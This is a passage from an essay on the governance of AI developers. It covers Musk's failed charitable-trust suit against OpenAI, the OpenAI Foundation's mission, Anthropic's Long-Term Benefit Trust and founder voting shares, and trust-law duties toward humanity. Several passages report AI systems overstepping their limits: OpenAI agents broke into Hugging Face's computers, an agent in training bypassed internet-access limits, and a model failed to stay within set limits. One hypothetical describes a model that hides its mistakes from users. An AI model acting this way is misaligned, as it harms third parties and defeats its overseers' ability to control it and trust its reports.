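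None of this evidence decided the case. The law gave Musk three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so he could not claim for harm from before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the claims as late, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

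On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. This was the first question on their form, so they never reached the others (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding as her own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

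OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. That goes further than the verdict, which covered only whether Musk had sued in time. Musk also goes too far when he says nobody who followed the case can doubt that the defendants stole a charity.

Musk promised to appeal, but he does not appear to have done so on the charitable trust claim by early October 2026. This may be partly because parties must normally wait for a final judgment, and other parts of his lawsuit are unfinished. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that in July the judge appointed a mediator for his antitrust claims and everything else outstanding. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal in a separate case, in which xAI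 accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

### Who else could have sued

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the obvious candidates to enforce this duty. California's declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025, and both states instead negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring. When the restructuring was complete, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it. But the agreement reserves California's other rights, and OpenAI accepted that a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the agreement's terms. Musk's lawsuit failed because he filed it too late, but California law generally gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so the state would still have time to sue over OpenAI's decisions of 2019.

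The nonprofit could have sued people who misused its assets, but its board, which includes Altman, would have had to authorise the case. An individual director could sometimes sue on its behalf. Since the restructuring, shareholders with at least 2% of OpenAI Group can ask a Delaware court to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. Microsoft holds enough shares to do this, but as an investor it would have little reason to argue that OpenAI put too much weight on profit.

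Nearly everyone else would have to persuade one of these people to act. In 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief supporting Musk's case, which was about all they could do. A ChatGPT user in Nairobi is a beneficiary by the Delaware attorney general's description, but can't vote for her and has no right to make her sue.

### The charge that the mission is cover

Critics say that a promise to benefit all of humanity lets a few people control a powerful technology while claiming to act for everyone. The charge does not depend on anyone being insincere. Altman and his colleagues may believe every word of the mission and still use it to justify whatever they wanted to do anyway. Three tests help to show whether the promise limits them:

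- Does the mission rule out any choice?
- Can an outsider enforce it?
- Has it ever cost those in control something they wanted?

#### Choices the mission rules out

OpenAI has used its mission to support opposite plans. In December 2024 it argued that the business had to leave the nonprofit's control to advance the mission. Ten months later, in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor praised a structure that kept the nonprofit in control, calling it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. If both arrangements served the mission, the directors could get little guidance from it in choosing between them.

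OpenAI has also shortened its description of its mission. Its tax return for 2023 described the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, filed in late 2025, mentioned only ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Critics noticed the loss of "safely", but the Charter had already used the shorter wording in 2018. Delaware's account of the mission in October 2025 still included "safe development", and the directors' legal duties depend on the certificate of incorporation rather than on a tax return. The change is better evidence of how OpenAI wants to present itself than of what it is allowed to do. The missing words about financial return seem at least as revealing, because OpenAI now has shareholders who expect a financial return.

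The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety is more precise, but it only rules out one reason for releasing a model. Directors can still approve the release for other reasons. Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion a year and carry a small risk of serious harm. A director can't count the investors' share of the $5 billion in favour of release. She can still argue that higher profits raise the value of the Foundation's shares, which pay for medical research, and that this benefits humanity. Taylor likewise writes that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds. A director could make this argument honestly, since the Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

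The Charter's promise to help a rival comes closest to prohibiting specific conduct by OpenAI. The attorneys general made the company adopt the Charter as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival shared its values.

#### Enforcement by outsiders

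The attorneys general have done more than critics of self-appointed guardians might expect. OpenAI wanted to separate the business from the nonprofit but could not do so over their objections. They then obtained about twenty commitments, including the safety committee's power to halt releases, a majority of independent directors at the company and an annual public report. OpenAI's executives must meet California's lawyers every quarter, and OpenAI must pay for experts to help the state review major changes. The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's purpose, while Ann Cracherode's gift to the Bishop of Durham had nobody to enforce it.

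But these enforcers are elected by particular states. The California agreement opens with several clauses about the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI will bring, and its first commitment is to keep the headquarters in the state. An attorney general negotiating only for humanity would have little reason to care about the location. California and OpenAI can also end the agreement by mutual written consent, without anyone else's approval. An attorney general who wanted to challenge a release would need to know what the safety committee had been told, so unpublished rules and meetings a few times a year are a weak basis for acting in time.

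#### What the mission has cost

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman, an apparent counterexample, lasted five days, and three of the four directors responsible lost their seats. The profit caps would have been expensive for investors, but OpenAI removed them, and they are not known to have cost anyone money before then. State officials, rather than the nonprofit's own board, made OpenAI's leaders give up the December 2024 plan.

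The events of 2026 are the best evidence against Weissman's 2025 view. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*.

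OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes a much wider pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

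These decisions almost certainly lost OpenAI money and delayed it relative to its competitors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. They are therefore evidence against the claim that its leaders never give up anything for safety, but weaker evidence that the mission was the reason. Any company whose systems had broken into another firm's computers would have had to consider lawsuits, regulators and frightened customers, and might well have paused even if no charity controlled it.

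*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch, states that the safety committee has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, whose release began in early September. But Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its safety measures, so it is hard to tell whether the committee pressed a reluctant management to stop in August or learned of a decision management had already made.

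OpenAI's mission does have some effect. Because OpenAI was a charity, two attorneys general had the authority to stop its leaders from removing the nonprofit's control, which they could not have done to an ordinary company. The charge that the mission is a cover is more convincing as a complaint about who interprets it. Apart from the attorneys general, the Foundation's directors decide what benefits humanity. They choose their own successors, as the guardians criticised by Fried and Reiter did, and most of them also help to run the company.

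Christiano's appointment brought in someone willing to criticise the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he roughly estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI could meet that standard by publishing the committee's powers and its reasons for each major decision. The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which the committee stopped the release of a profitable model that management wanted to release and had no pressing legal or commercial reason to delay.

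## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whereas OpenAI put a charity in control of its business. The trust is a small group of outsiders who elect most of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. It began work in 2023. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, under an arrangement that gives its seven founders just over half of the votes on most other matters. Together with the employees, the founders can apparently overrule the trust.

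### The 2023 design

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The company and its lawyers spent two years turning the committee into a trust, then gave the trust a new class of shares, Class T, used mainly to elect and remove directors.

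Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to people whom a dangerous model might harm but who have no contract with the company, and so cannot protect themselves as a business customer can by refusing a bad deal. It wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. For example, the trustees would make sure that the company's leaders had good reasons to test new models for catastrophic risks and not just to be the first to release them.

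Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explain its rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves one year at a time so that the others regularly reconsider the appointment. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

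The trust's purpose is the same as Anthropic's, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. But the trustees must ensure that the company combines this mission with the pursuit of profit, so a trustee who wanted Anthropic to ignore profit would probably exceed the trust's terms.

A purpose trust needs someone to enforce it, and Delaware law lets the trust's founding document name that enforcer. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trustees are supposed to keep these same parties in check. The company and these stockholders would have a motive to sue trustees who neglected investors, but very little motive to sue trustees who allowed a profitable but dangerous release.

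At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and the company promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years. It argued that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to present the trust as an example for others.

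### Filling the seats

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who each ran a charity working on poverty or health; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a group of charities; and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny and Christiano had left by October 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court, joined in January 2026. Robinson left around the same time and praised the leadership's commitment to safety in Anthropic's announcement.

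Later in 2026 the trustees appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic then listed four trustees: Bernanke, Cuéllar, Shah and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one left from 2023.

The trustees were slow to use their power over the board. In late 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust elected one of the five directors. But the first director it appointed, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, did not join until May 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, doubted that the appointment was on schedule. The schedule depended partly on fundraising, and Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year, so the trustees may have been entitled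 to more seats than they had filled.

On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority, well over a year before its deadline. The trust's four appointees were Narasimhan, Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

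The trust's majority on the board lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him by 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. It then had three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* also notes that the company's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say who had appointed him, so outsiders had to infer by elimination that the trust had. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" in 2026 to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority of the board.

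### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The public version of its application followed on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
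| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

General matters include shareholders' proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a single Class F share and stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the founders decide how to use it by majority, with one vote each.

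Four founders can therefore control almost any general vote. Financial Express reports that each founder's own Class A shares carry about 1.6% of the total votes after the offering, so these four would have only about 6.4% without the special share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic told investors the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The article adds that Amodei needs at least three of his co-founders to agree with him, whereas power at SpaceX is concentrated in Elon Musk.

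According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares. The planned "public benefit fund" would hold them too, so it would have no votes. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer.

Because the independent trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

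### The seventh seat

By loops's count, the board had seven seats before the listing. Common stockholders chose the Amodeis for two of them, preferred stockholders chose Razavi for one, and the trust filled the other four.

The listing made little formal difference to the trust's four board seats but a large difference to the other three. Under the S-1, the founders have 50.1% of the vote for every director the trust doesn't choose. They can now fill all three seats, including the one previously reserved for investors, even if every other shareholder votes against them.

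The trust needs its fourth seat to hold a majority of the seven directors. Anthropic states that the trust's directors will together make up a majority, so the trust should control this seat too. But Anthropic also states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them, which leaves room for exceptions, and thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. A right to influence the fourth appointment would be far more valuable to the founders or the company than a similar right over a seat they already control.

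### Overruling or ending the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways of changing the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The majority needed for the third route would grow as the trust gained power. Earlier reports put the required majority at 85% of shareholder votes. Morley and colleagues call this route a failsafe to protect stockholders from the trustees, but critics saw it as the trust's main weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In 2024 the obvious worry was that Amazon and Google, which had supplied most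 of the money, would use their votes to get rid of the trust.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as amended in September 2026, did not by itself give stockholders the power to dissolve the trust. According to loops, the Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the trust agreed. He concluded that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. He also called for the release of a voting agreement that might require the trustees to choose directors in particular ways.

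Amazon and Google are a smaller threat now that their shares have no votes, but the founders are much stronger. thezvi reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which each person receives almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. Long-serving staff with the largest pledges will therefore have the most influence. They don't keep the money from the pledged shares, but a higher share price still means more for the causes they support.

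This makes the trust's position weaker than its majority on the board suggests. The founders and employees both work for the company that the trust is supposed to oversee, and together they could end the trust without the agreement of anyone outside the company. But the founders can't do this alone, and the employees may refuse to help them.

Outside investors have lost most of their power to end the trust. If the old 85% threshold still applied and the founders' special share counted towards it, the founders would have about 61% of the votes, including those from their own Class A shares. Everyone else would have about 39%, far too few to end the trust without the founders. The founders would need only about three fifths of the remaining votes to end it.

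The advantage that Fried and Reiter saw in Anthropic's arrangement therefore largely disappears if investors can act only with the founders' support.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. According to The Standard, even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. But the new holder could choose directors who interpreted those provisions very loosely.

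### When the founders leave

The founders' special share is not permanent. Under the reported terms, if the number of remaining founders, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, and Anthropic cancels the share at the end of it. For example, if the fifth founder to leave did so on 1 March 2030, the transition would begin on 30 May 2030 and the share would be cancelled on 23 August 2031, almost eighteen months after that departure.

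The share keeps its full voting weight as founders leave. Seven founders need four votes to direct it, five need three, and three need two. Two people could therefore control 50.1% of the votes at one of the world's most valuable companies before the countdown starts.

Once the share is gone, public investors will have much more say over the directors whom the trust does not choose, though they may have to wait to use it. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving for three years. A buyer of most of the Class A shares might need three annual elections to replace all the directors whom shareholders elect, and the trust's directors could still outvote the new ones.

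The employees' Class E shares will expire at the same time, so employees and founders could no longer act together against the trust. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will be strongest only after the most important decisions have been made.

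### A costly delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in 25% of its revenue, but in tests the model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. Dario Amodei wants to release it with a warning, while the safety staff want three months to correct the fault. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, that delay would cost about $4.2 billion.

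The trustees can't dismiss Amodei or order him to wait. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they act through the directors they elect. If the question reaches the board and all four trust directors vote for the delay, they win four to three. Public investors who want the $4.2 billion can do nothing about it, because they can't remove the trust's directors and would lose any general vote in which the founders opposed them.

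The result is fragile, however. If Kreps's old seat were still empty, the vote would be three to three, and under the rule in force before the listing Amodei could break the tie in favour of release. The vote would also favour release if one of the four trust directors were persuaded that a warning was enough. The trustees could replace that director, but they would first have to find out about the vote and choose somebody else, and by then customers might already be using the model.

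If the four trust directors insist on the delay and the founders decide it is a serious mistake, the founders would have to ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Some employees would want the higher share price. Others would side with their colleagues on the safety staff, and the founders might not want a public fight with them over $4.2 billion. Anthropic's employees could overrule the trust by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did to defeat their board in 2023.

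The arrangement is most reliable when the founders themselves want to wait. Shareholders at an ordinary listed company could vote out directors who gave up $4.2 billion, or sell to a bidder who promised to release the model immediately. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust's directors could ignore shareholders who objected. Anthropic had also already warned investors before the listing that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

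### How well the trust is insulated

Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that it is better protected from the stock market than almost any other company of its size. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company told investors that its voting structure would make an unwanted takeover harder. It also had no urgent need to raise money, since it held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

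Besides votes, Anthropic faces commercial pressure from its commitments to buy computing capacity, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. These include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic must pay however much capacity it uses. A director considering a long delay would have to consider how the company would pay. Google and Amazon have no votes, but Anthropic depends on them for the computers that run its models. thezvi also notes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research.

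The trustees are unusually independent of Anthropic's profits, since they hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service. The directors they appoint are less independent. Financial Express reports that Hastings has stock awards of 9,410 shares, and that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Liddell also had a proposed purchase of $3 million. These sums are small for someone as rich as Hastings, and the fund's money would go to charity. But the trust took great care to choose trustees with no stake in Anthropic, and it could have asked the same of its directors.

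In 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure and told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis. Hadfield seems to be right, because a board with four trust directors could dismiss Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, if all four agreed. The founders and employees could then try to overrule the trust, so they would at least have a legal way to contest the dismissal before anyone threatened to leave.

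The founders' control is harder to defend than the trust's. The trust was supposed to be useful even if the founders' judgment failed, but the founders can overrule it with help from their own staff. The structure therefore protects the mission much better from investors than from the founders. Supporters can point out that the seven founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, have stayed together since 2021, and know far more about AI than most investors or trustees do.

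The trustees' dependence on the company adds to this problem. Anthropic chose the first trustees and has a right to comment on every new one, while no outside body can nominate a trustee or object to one. The secrecy of the trust agreement made the problem worse, because for three years outsiders could not check what the trustees had to do or how easily somebody could remove their powers. Anthropic could have published the agreement at any time without revealing anything about its models.

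thezvi calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The four trustees whom Anthropic listed when Bernanke joined have experience of health, law, economics and national security, but none is a technical AI safety researcher. Nor are Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee. There is something to be said for people like Bernanke, who has had to make large decisions quickly with incomplete information. Trustees also don't need to test models themselves, since they can request information and resources from the company. But they need to know what to ask for, and how to tell whether the answer is a good one. The trust has room for a fifth member, and the trustees could give that seat to someone with Christiano's background.

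## Duties of loyalty, care and impartiality, and who can enforce them

American trust law gives trustees three main duties: to act only for the beneficiaries, to be careful, and to be fair when the beneficiaries' interests conflict. These duties appear in sections 77 to 79 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, which the American Law Institute's *Trusts* describes as guidance for legislators, judges and lawyers. Directors of AI companies owe the duties of company directors, which are mostly looser, so for them trust law is a standard of comparison more than a set of binding rules.

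### Loyalty

A trustee must manage the trust solely in the beneficiaries' interest. In the leading English case, *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have renewed it. If trustees could keep whatever their beneficiaries failed to get, they would have less reason to try to get it for them.

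American courts are just as strict about a trustee who buys trust property. A beneficiary can have the sale cancelled without showing that the price was unfair. If a trustee of an AI developer owned $10 million of its shares and expected a release to raise their price by 5%, she could expect to gain $500,000 by voting for it. A court could cancel her vote but not undo the release, so the rule would have to stop her from voting or from owning the shares. Anthropic's trustees meet this standard because they hold no equity, though some of the directors they elect do not meet it.

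Private use of an unreleased model raises a similar problem. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor had bought shares using information he got while acting for the trust. The trust profited too, but the House of Lords made him give up his own profit, less an allowance for his work. A director who used an unreleased model to choose investments would be in much the same position. A company that keeps its best model to itself to speed up its research is harder to judge. This may serve the mission, but it also serves the shareholders, and to tell which came first, outsiders would need at least a record of how the company used the model and why.

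A developer may also favour its home government. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that in 2025 Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic also set up a council to advise it on helping the United States and allied democracies keep a technological lead. A company that acts for all humanity could defend this by arguing that everyone is safer if democracies lead. But the company earns money from the deal, and most of the supposed beneficiaries live outside the alliance, so it ought to make that argument to them as well as to the US government.

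### Care

The duty of care, which the Restatement calls prudence, requires "reasonable care, skill, and caution", as Lathrop GPM's *2023 Trustee Bootcamp Handout Duty of Prudence* (2024) puts it. In the leading American case, *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies that then lost value. The Massachusetts court refused to hold them liable for the loss, because they had invested as sensible people invest their own money. The judge wrote, "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard". By the same reasoning, a trustee who released an AI model after proper tests would not be at fault merely because something went wrong.

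The standard of care is higher for experts. According to the Restatement, as quoted by the law firm Mitchell, a trustee who has more skill than an ordinary person, or who was appointed because they claimed to, must use that skill. An AI company that presents itself as unusually careful should therefore be held to that standard. Its trustees would need to take expert advice on questions they could not judge themselves, and to supervise any outside tester they hired, since trustees must supervise the work they delegate.

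Prudent testing and security are harder to define when the technology is so new. Judges often look at what others in the same business do, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a trustee that guarded its model weights too weakly to keep out a foreign intelligence service could not excuse itself by showing that every other AI developer did the same.

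### Impartiality

A trustee with several beneficiaries must give due regard to each of them, which does not always mean equal shares. In *Dennis v. Rhode Island Hospital Trust* (1984), a bank had kept commercial buildings in Providence for decades. The family members then entitled to income received the rents, while the buildings lost value that would have gone to their descendants. The descendants sued, and an appeals court agreed that the bank had treated them unfairly.

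An AI trustee would face the same conflict between people alive now and people born later, and would also have to be fair to rich and poor countries, and to users and non-users. Users are easiest to hear because they pay and complain, but non-users may bear much of the risk. According to a judgment in CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter of an open casebook, it is improper for a trustee to submit "supinely" to what some beneficiaries want.

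### Release now or wait two years

Suppose a company has built a system that improves medical care. If released now, it would give each person in rich countries 30 extra days of healthy life over the next ten years, and each person in poorer countries, where fewer people can use it, 10 days. A two-year delay would reduce both gains by a fifth. People not yet born would each gain 20 days no matter when the system was released.

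The system also carries a small risk of a catastrophe that would cost everyone, including those born later, an average of 1,000 healthy days. The company puts the risk at 0.3% if it releases the system now and 0.1% if it spends two more years on safety. It could also compromise by supplying only clinics in poorer countries at first, which would give people there their full benefit at a risk of 0.2%. Each 0.1% of risk costs a person one day on average, so the expected gains per person are:

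| | Rich countries (1 billion people) | Poorer countries (7 billion) | Not yet born (10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 − 3 = 27 days | 10 − 3 = 7 days | 20 − 3 = 17 days |
| Clinics first | 24 − 2 = 22 days | 10 − 2 = 8 days | 20 − 2 = 18 days |
| Wait two years | 24 − 1 = 23 days | 8 − 1 = 7 days | 20 − 1 = 19 days |

Three reasonable ideas of fairness lead to three different decisions:

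- **Maximise the total.** Waiting gives 262 billion days, against 258 billion for clinics first and 246 billion for releasing now.
- **Protect the worst-off.** People in poorer countries gain least whatever happens, and they do best with clinics first.
- **Give each group equal weight, whatever its size.** Releasing now has the highest average across the three groups, at 17 days, against about 16.3 for waiting and 16 for clinics first.

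The last answer also depends on who draws up the groups. If everyone alive today is one group and everyone not yet born is the other, waiting is the best option, with an average of 14 days, compared with about 13.9 for clinics first and 13.3 for releasing now.

A trustee who had ignored one of the groups would have breached the duty of impartiality, but a judge would probably not interfere with any of these decisions if the trustee had considered all three. A trust for humanity would therefore need terms that specify which idea of fairness applies, or a fair way of choosing one.

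### Governments as fiduciaries

Ruth imposed these duties on Daniel in her will, but no settlor made the US government or an AI company a trustee for the world. Some legal scholars argue that power over other people carries such duties even without a settlor. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent set out the most detailed version of this argument in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2018) restates its main principle, that states may hold public power only if they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it. A law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets passes this test even though it limits free expression, but torture fails because nobody can claim to torture a man on his behalf.

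They also object to arbitrary power that its holder has never abused, because the people under it still depend on the holder's goodwill. If that applies to companies, the objection would hold even against a developer that had behaved perfectly, as long as nobody could stop it from behaving badly.

Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli law professor, is more concerned with what states owe to foreigners. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he compares a modern state to the owner of a small apartment in a crowded tower, and an old-fashioned sovereign to the owner of a large estate. His summary of the article in *AJIL Symposium* (2013) lists a state's minimum duties, which are to consider foreigners' interests, give the people it affects a voice, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so, or even at some loss in a catastrophe. Under these duties, a government deciding whether to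 allow the release of a risky model would have to hear from Kenyans as well as its own citizens, though it could still give its citizens priority.

European empires also called themselves trustees. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, accepts this history and keeps the word partly because of it, as a reminder that trustees are "inherently suspect" and must prove that they serve the beneficiaries. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, when discussing fairness between generations. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports much of his theory. But the opinion is advisory and concerns what states owe, so it would affect AI companies only through the governments that regulate them.

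Seth Davis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *The Private Law State* (2018) that the detailed rules of private trusts fit governments badly, while the general idea of a fiduciary is too vague to decide hard cases. For example, the general idea doesn't make humanity the beneficiary, since company directors are fiduciaries and generally owe their duties to shareholders alone. Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that they never meant to copy private law. They rely on moral principles against using people and dominating them, which they think international law already contains. This is a fair defence of their theory, but it concedes most of Davis's point, because the theory then rests on those principles and the word "fiduciary" adds little.

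Davis, in *The false promise of fiduciary government*, also describes what happened when American courts treated the government as a trustee. The United States manages property for Native American tribes, and the Jicarilla Apache Nation, which alleged that its funds had been mismanaged, asked for government documents about them. A private trustee would have had to hand over legal advice about running the trust, but in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to, because it represents many competing public interests. An AI company that claimed to serve everybody could give any particular group the same reason for refusing.

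Another objection is that a fiduciary may have divided loyalties. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed that online platforms should owe fiduciary duties to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that directors of a company such as Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users (LPE Project, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*). In the full article of the same title, Khan and Pozen (2019) also warn that the proposal could make people complacent about the platforms' power and put them off stronger regulation.

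The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* answers that Khan and Pozen's point about divided loyalties misreads company law, and that asset managers already work under duties of this kind. The point is even easier to answer in law for OpenAI and Anthropic, because public benefit corporations must weigh interests besides those of shareholders. But a law that allows a director to put the public first does not give her a reason to do so when her shares and her job depend on investors. Khan and Pozen's warning about complacency seems stronger, since a company can very easily adopt the language of trusteeship.

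Other scholars try to avoid naming a beneficiary. Miller and Gold point out that many fiduciaries serve an abstract purpose instead of particular people. Their description fits Anthropic's trust well, though the trust still needs an enforcer.

### Comparing the means of enforcement

| Means | Example | Who can use it | Open to people outside the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Mono Lake; Musk v. Altman | Citizens, in some state courts; donors and shareholders in some cases | Mainly as shareholders |
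| Attorney general | OpenAI's restructuring | The official | They can write to the official, who need not act |
| Petition | Trusteeship Council | Anyone | Yes, but no body for AI has a similar procedure |
| Named enforcer | Anthropic's trust | The company and some long-term stockholders | Only as one of those stockholders |
| Published accounts | OpenAI's annual report to the public | Anyone | Yes |
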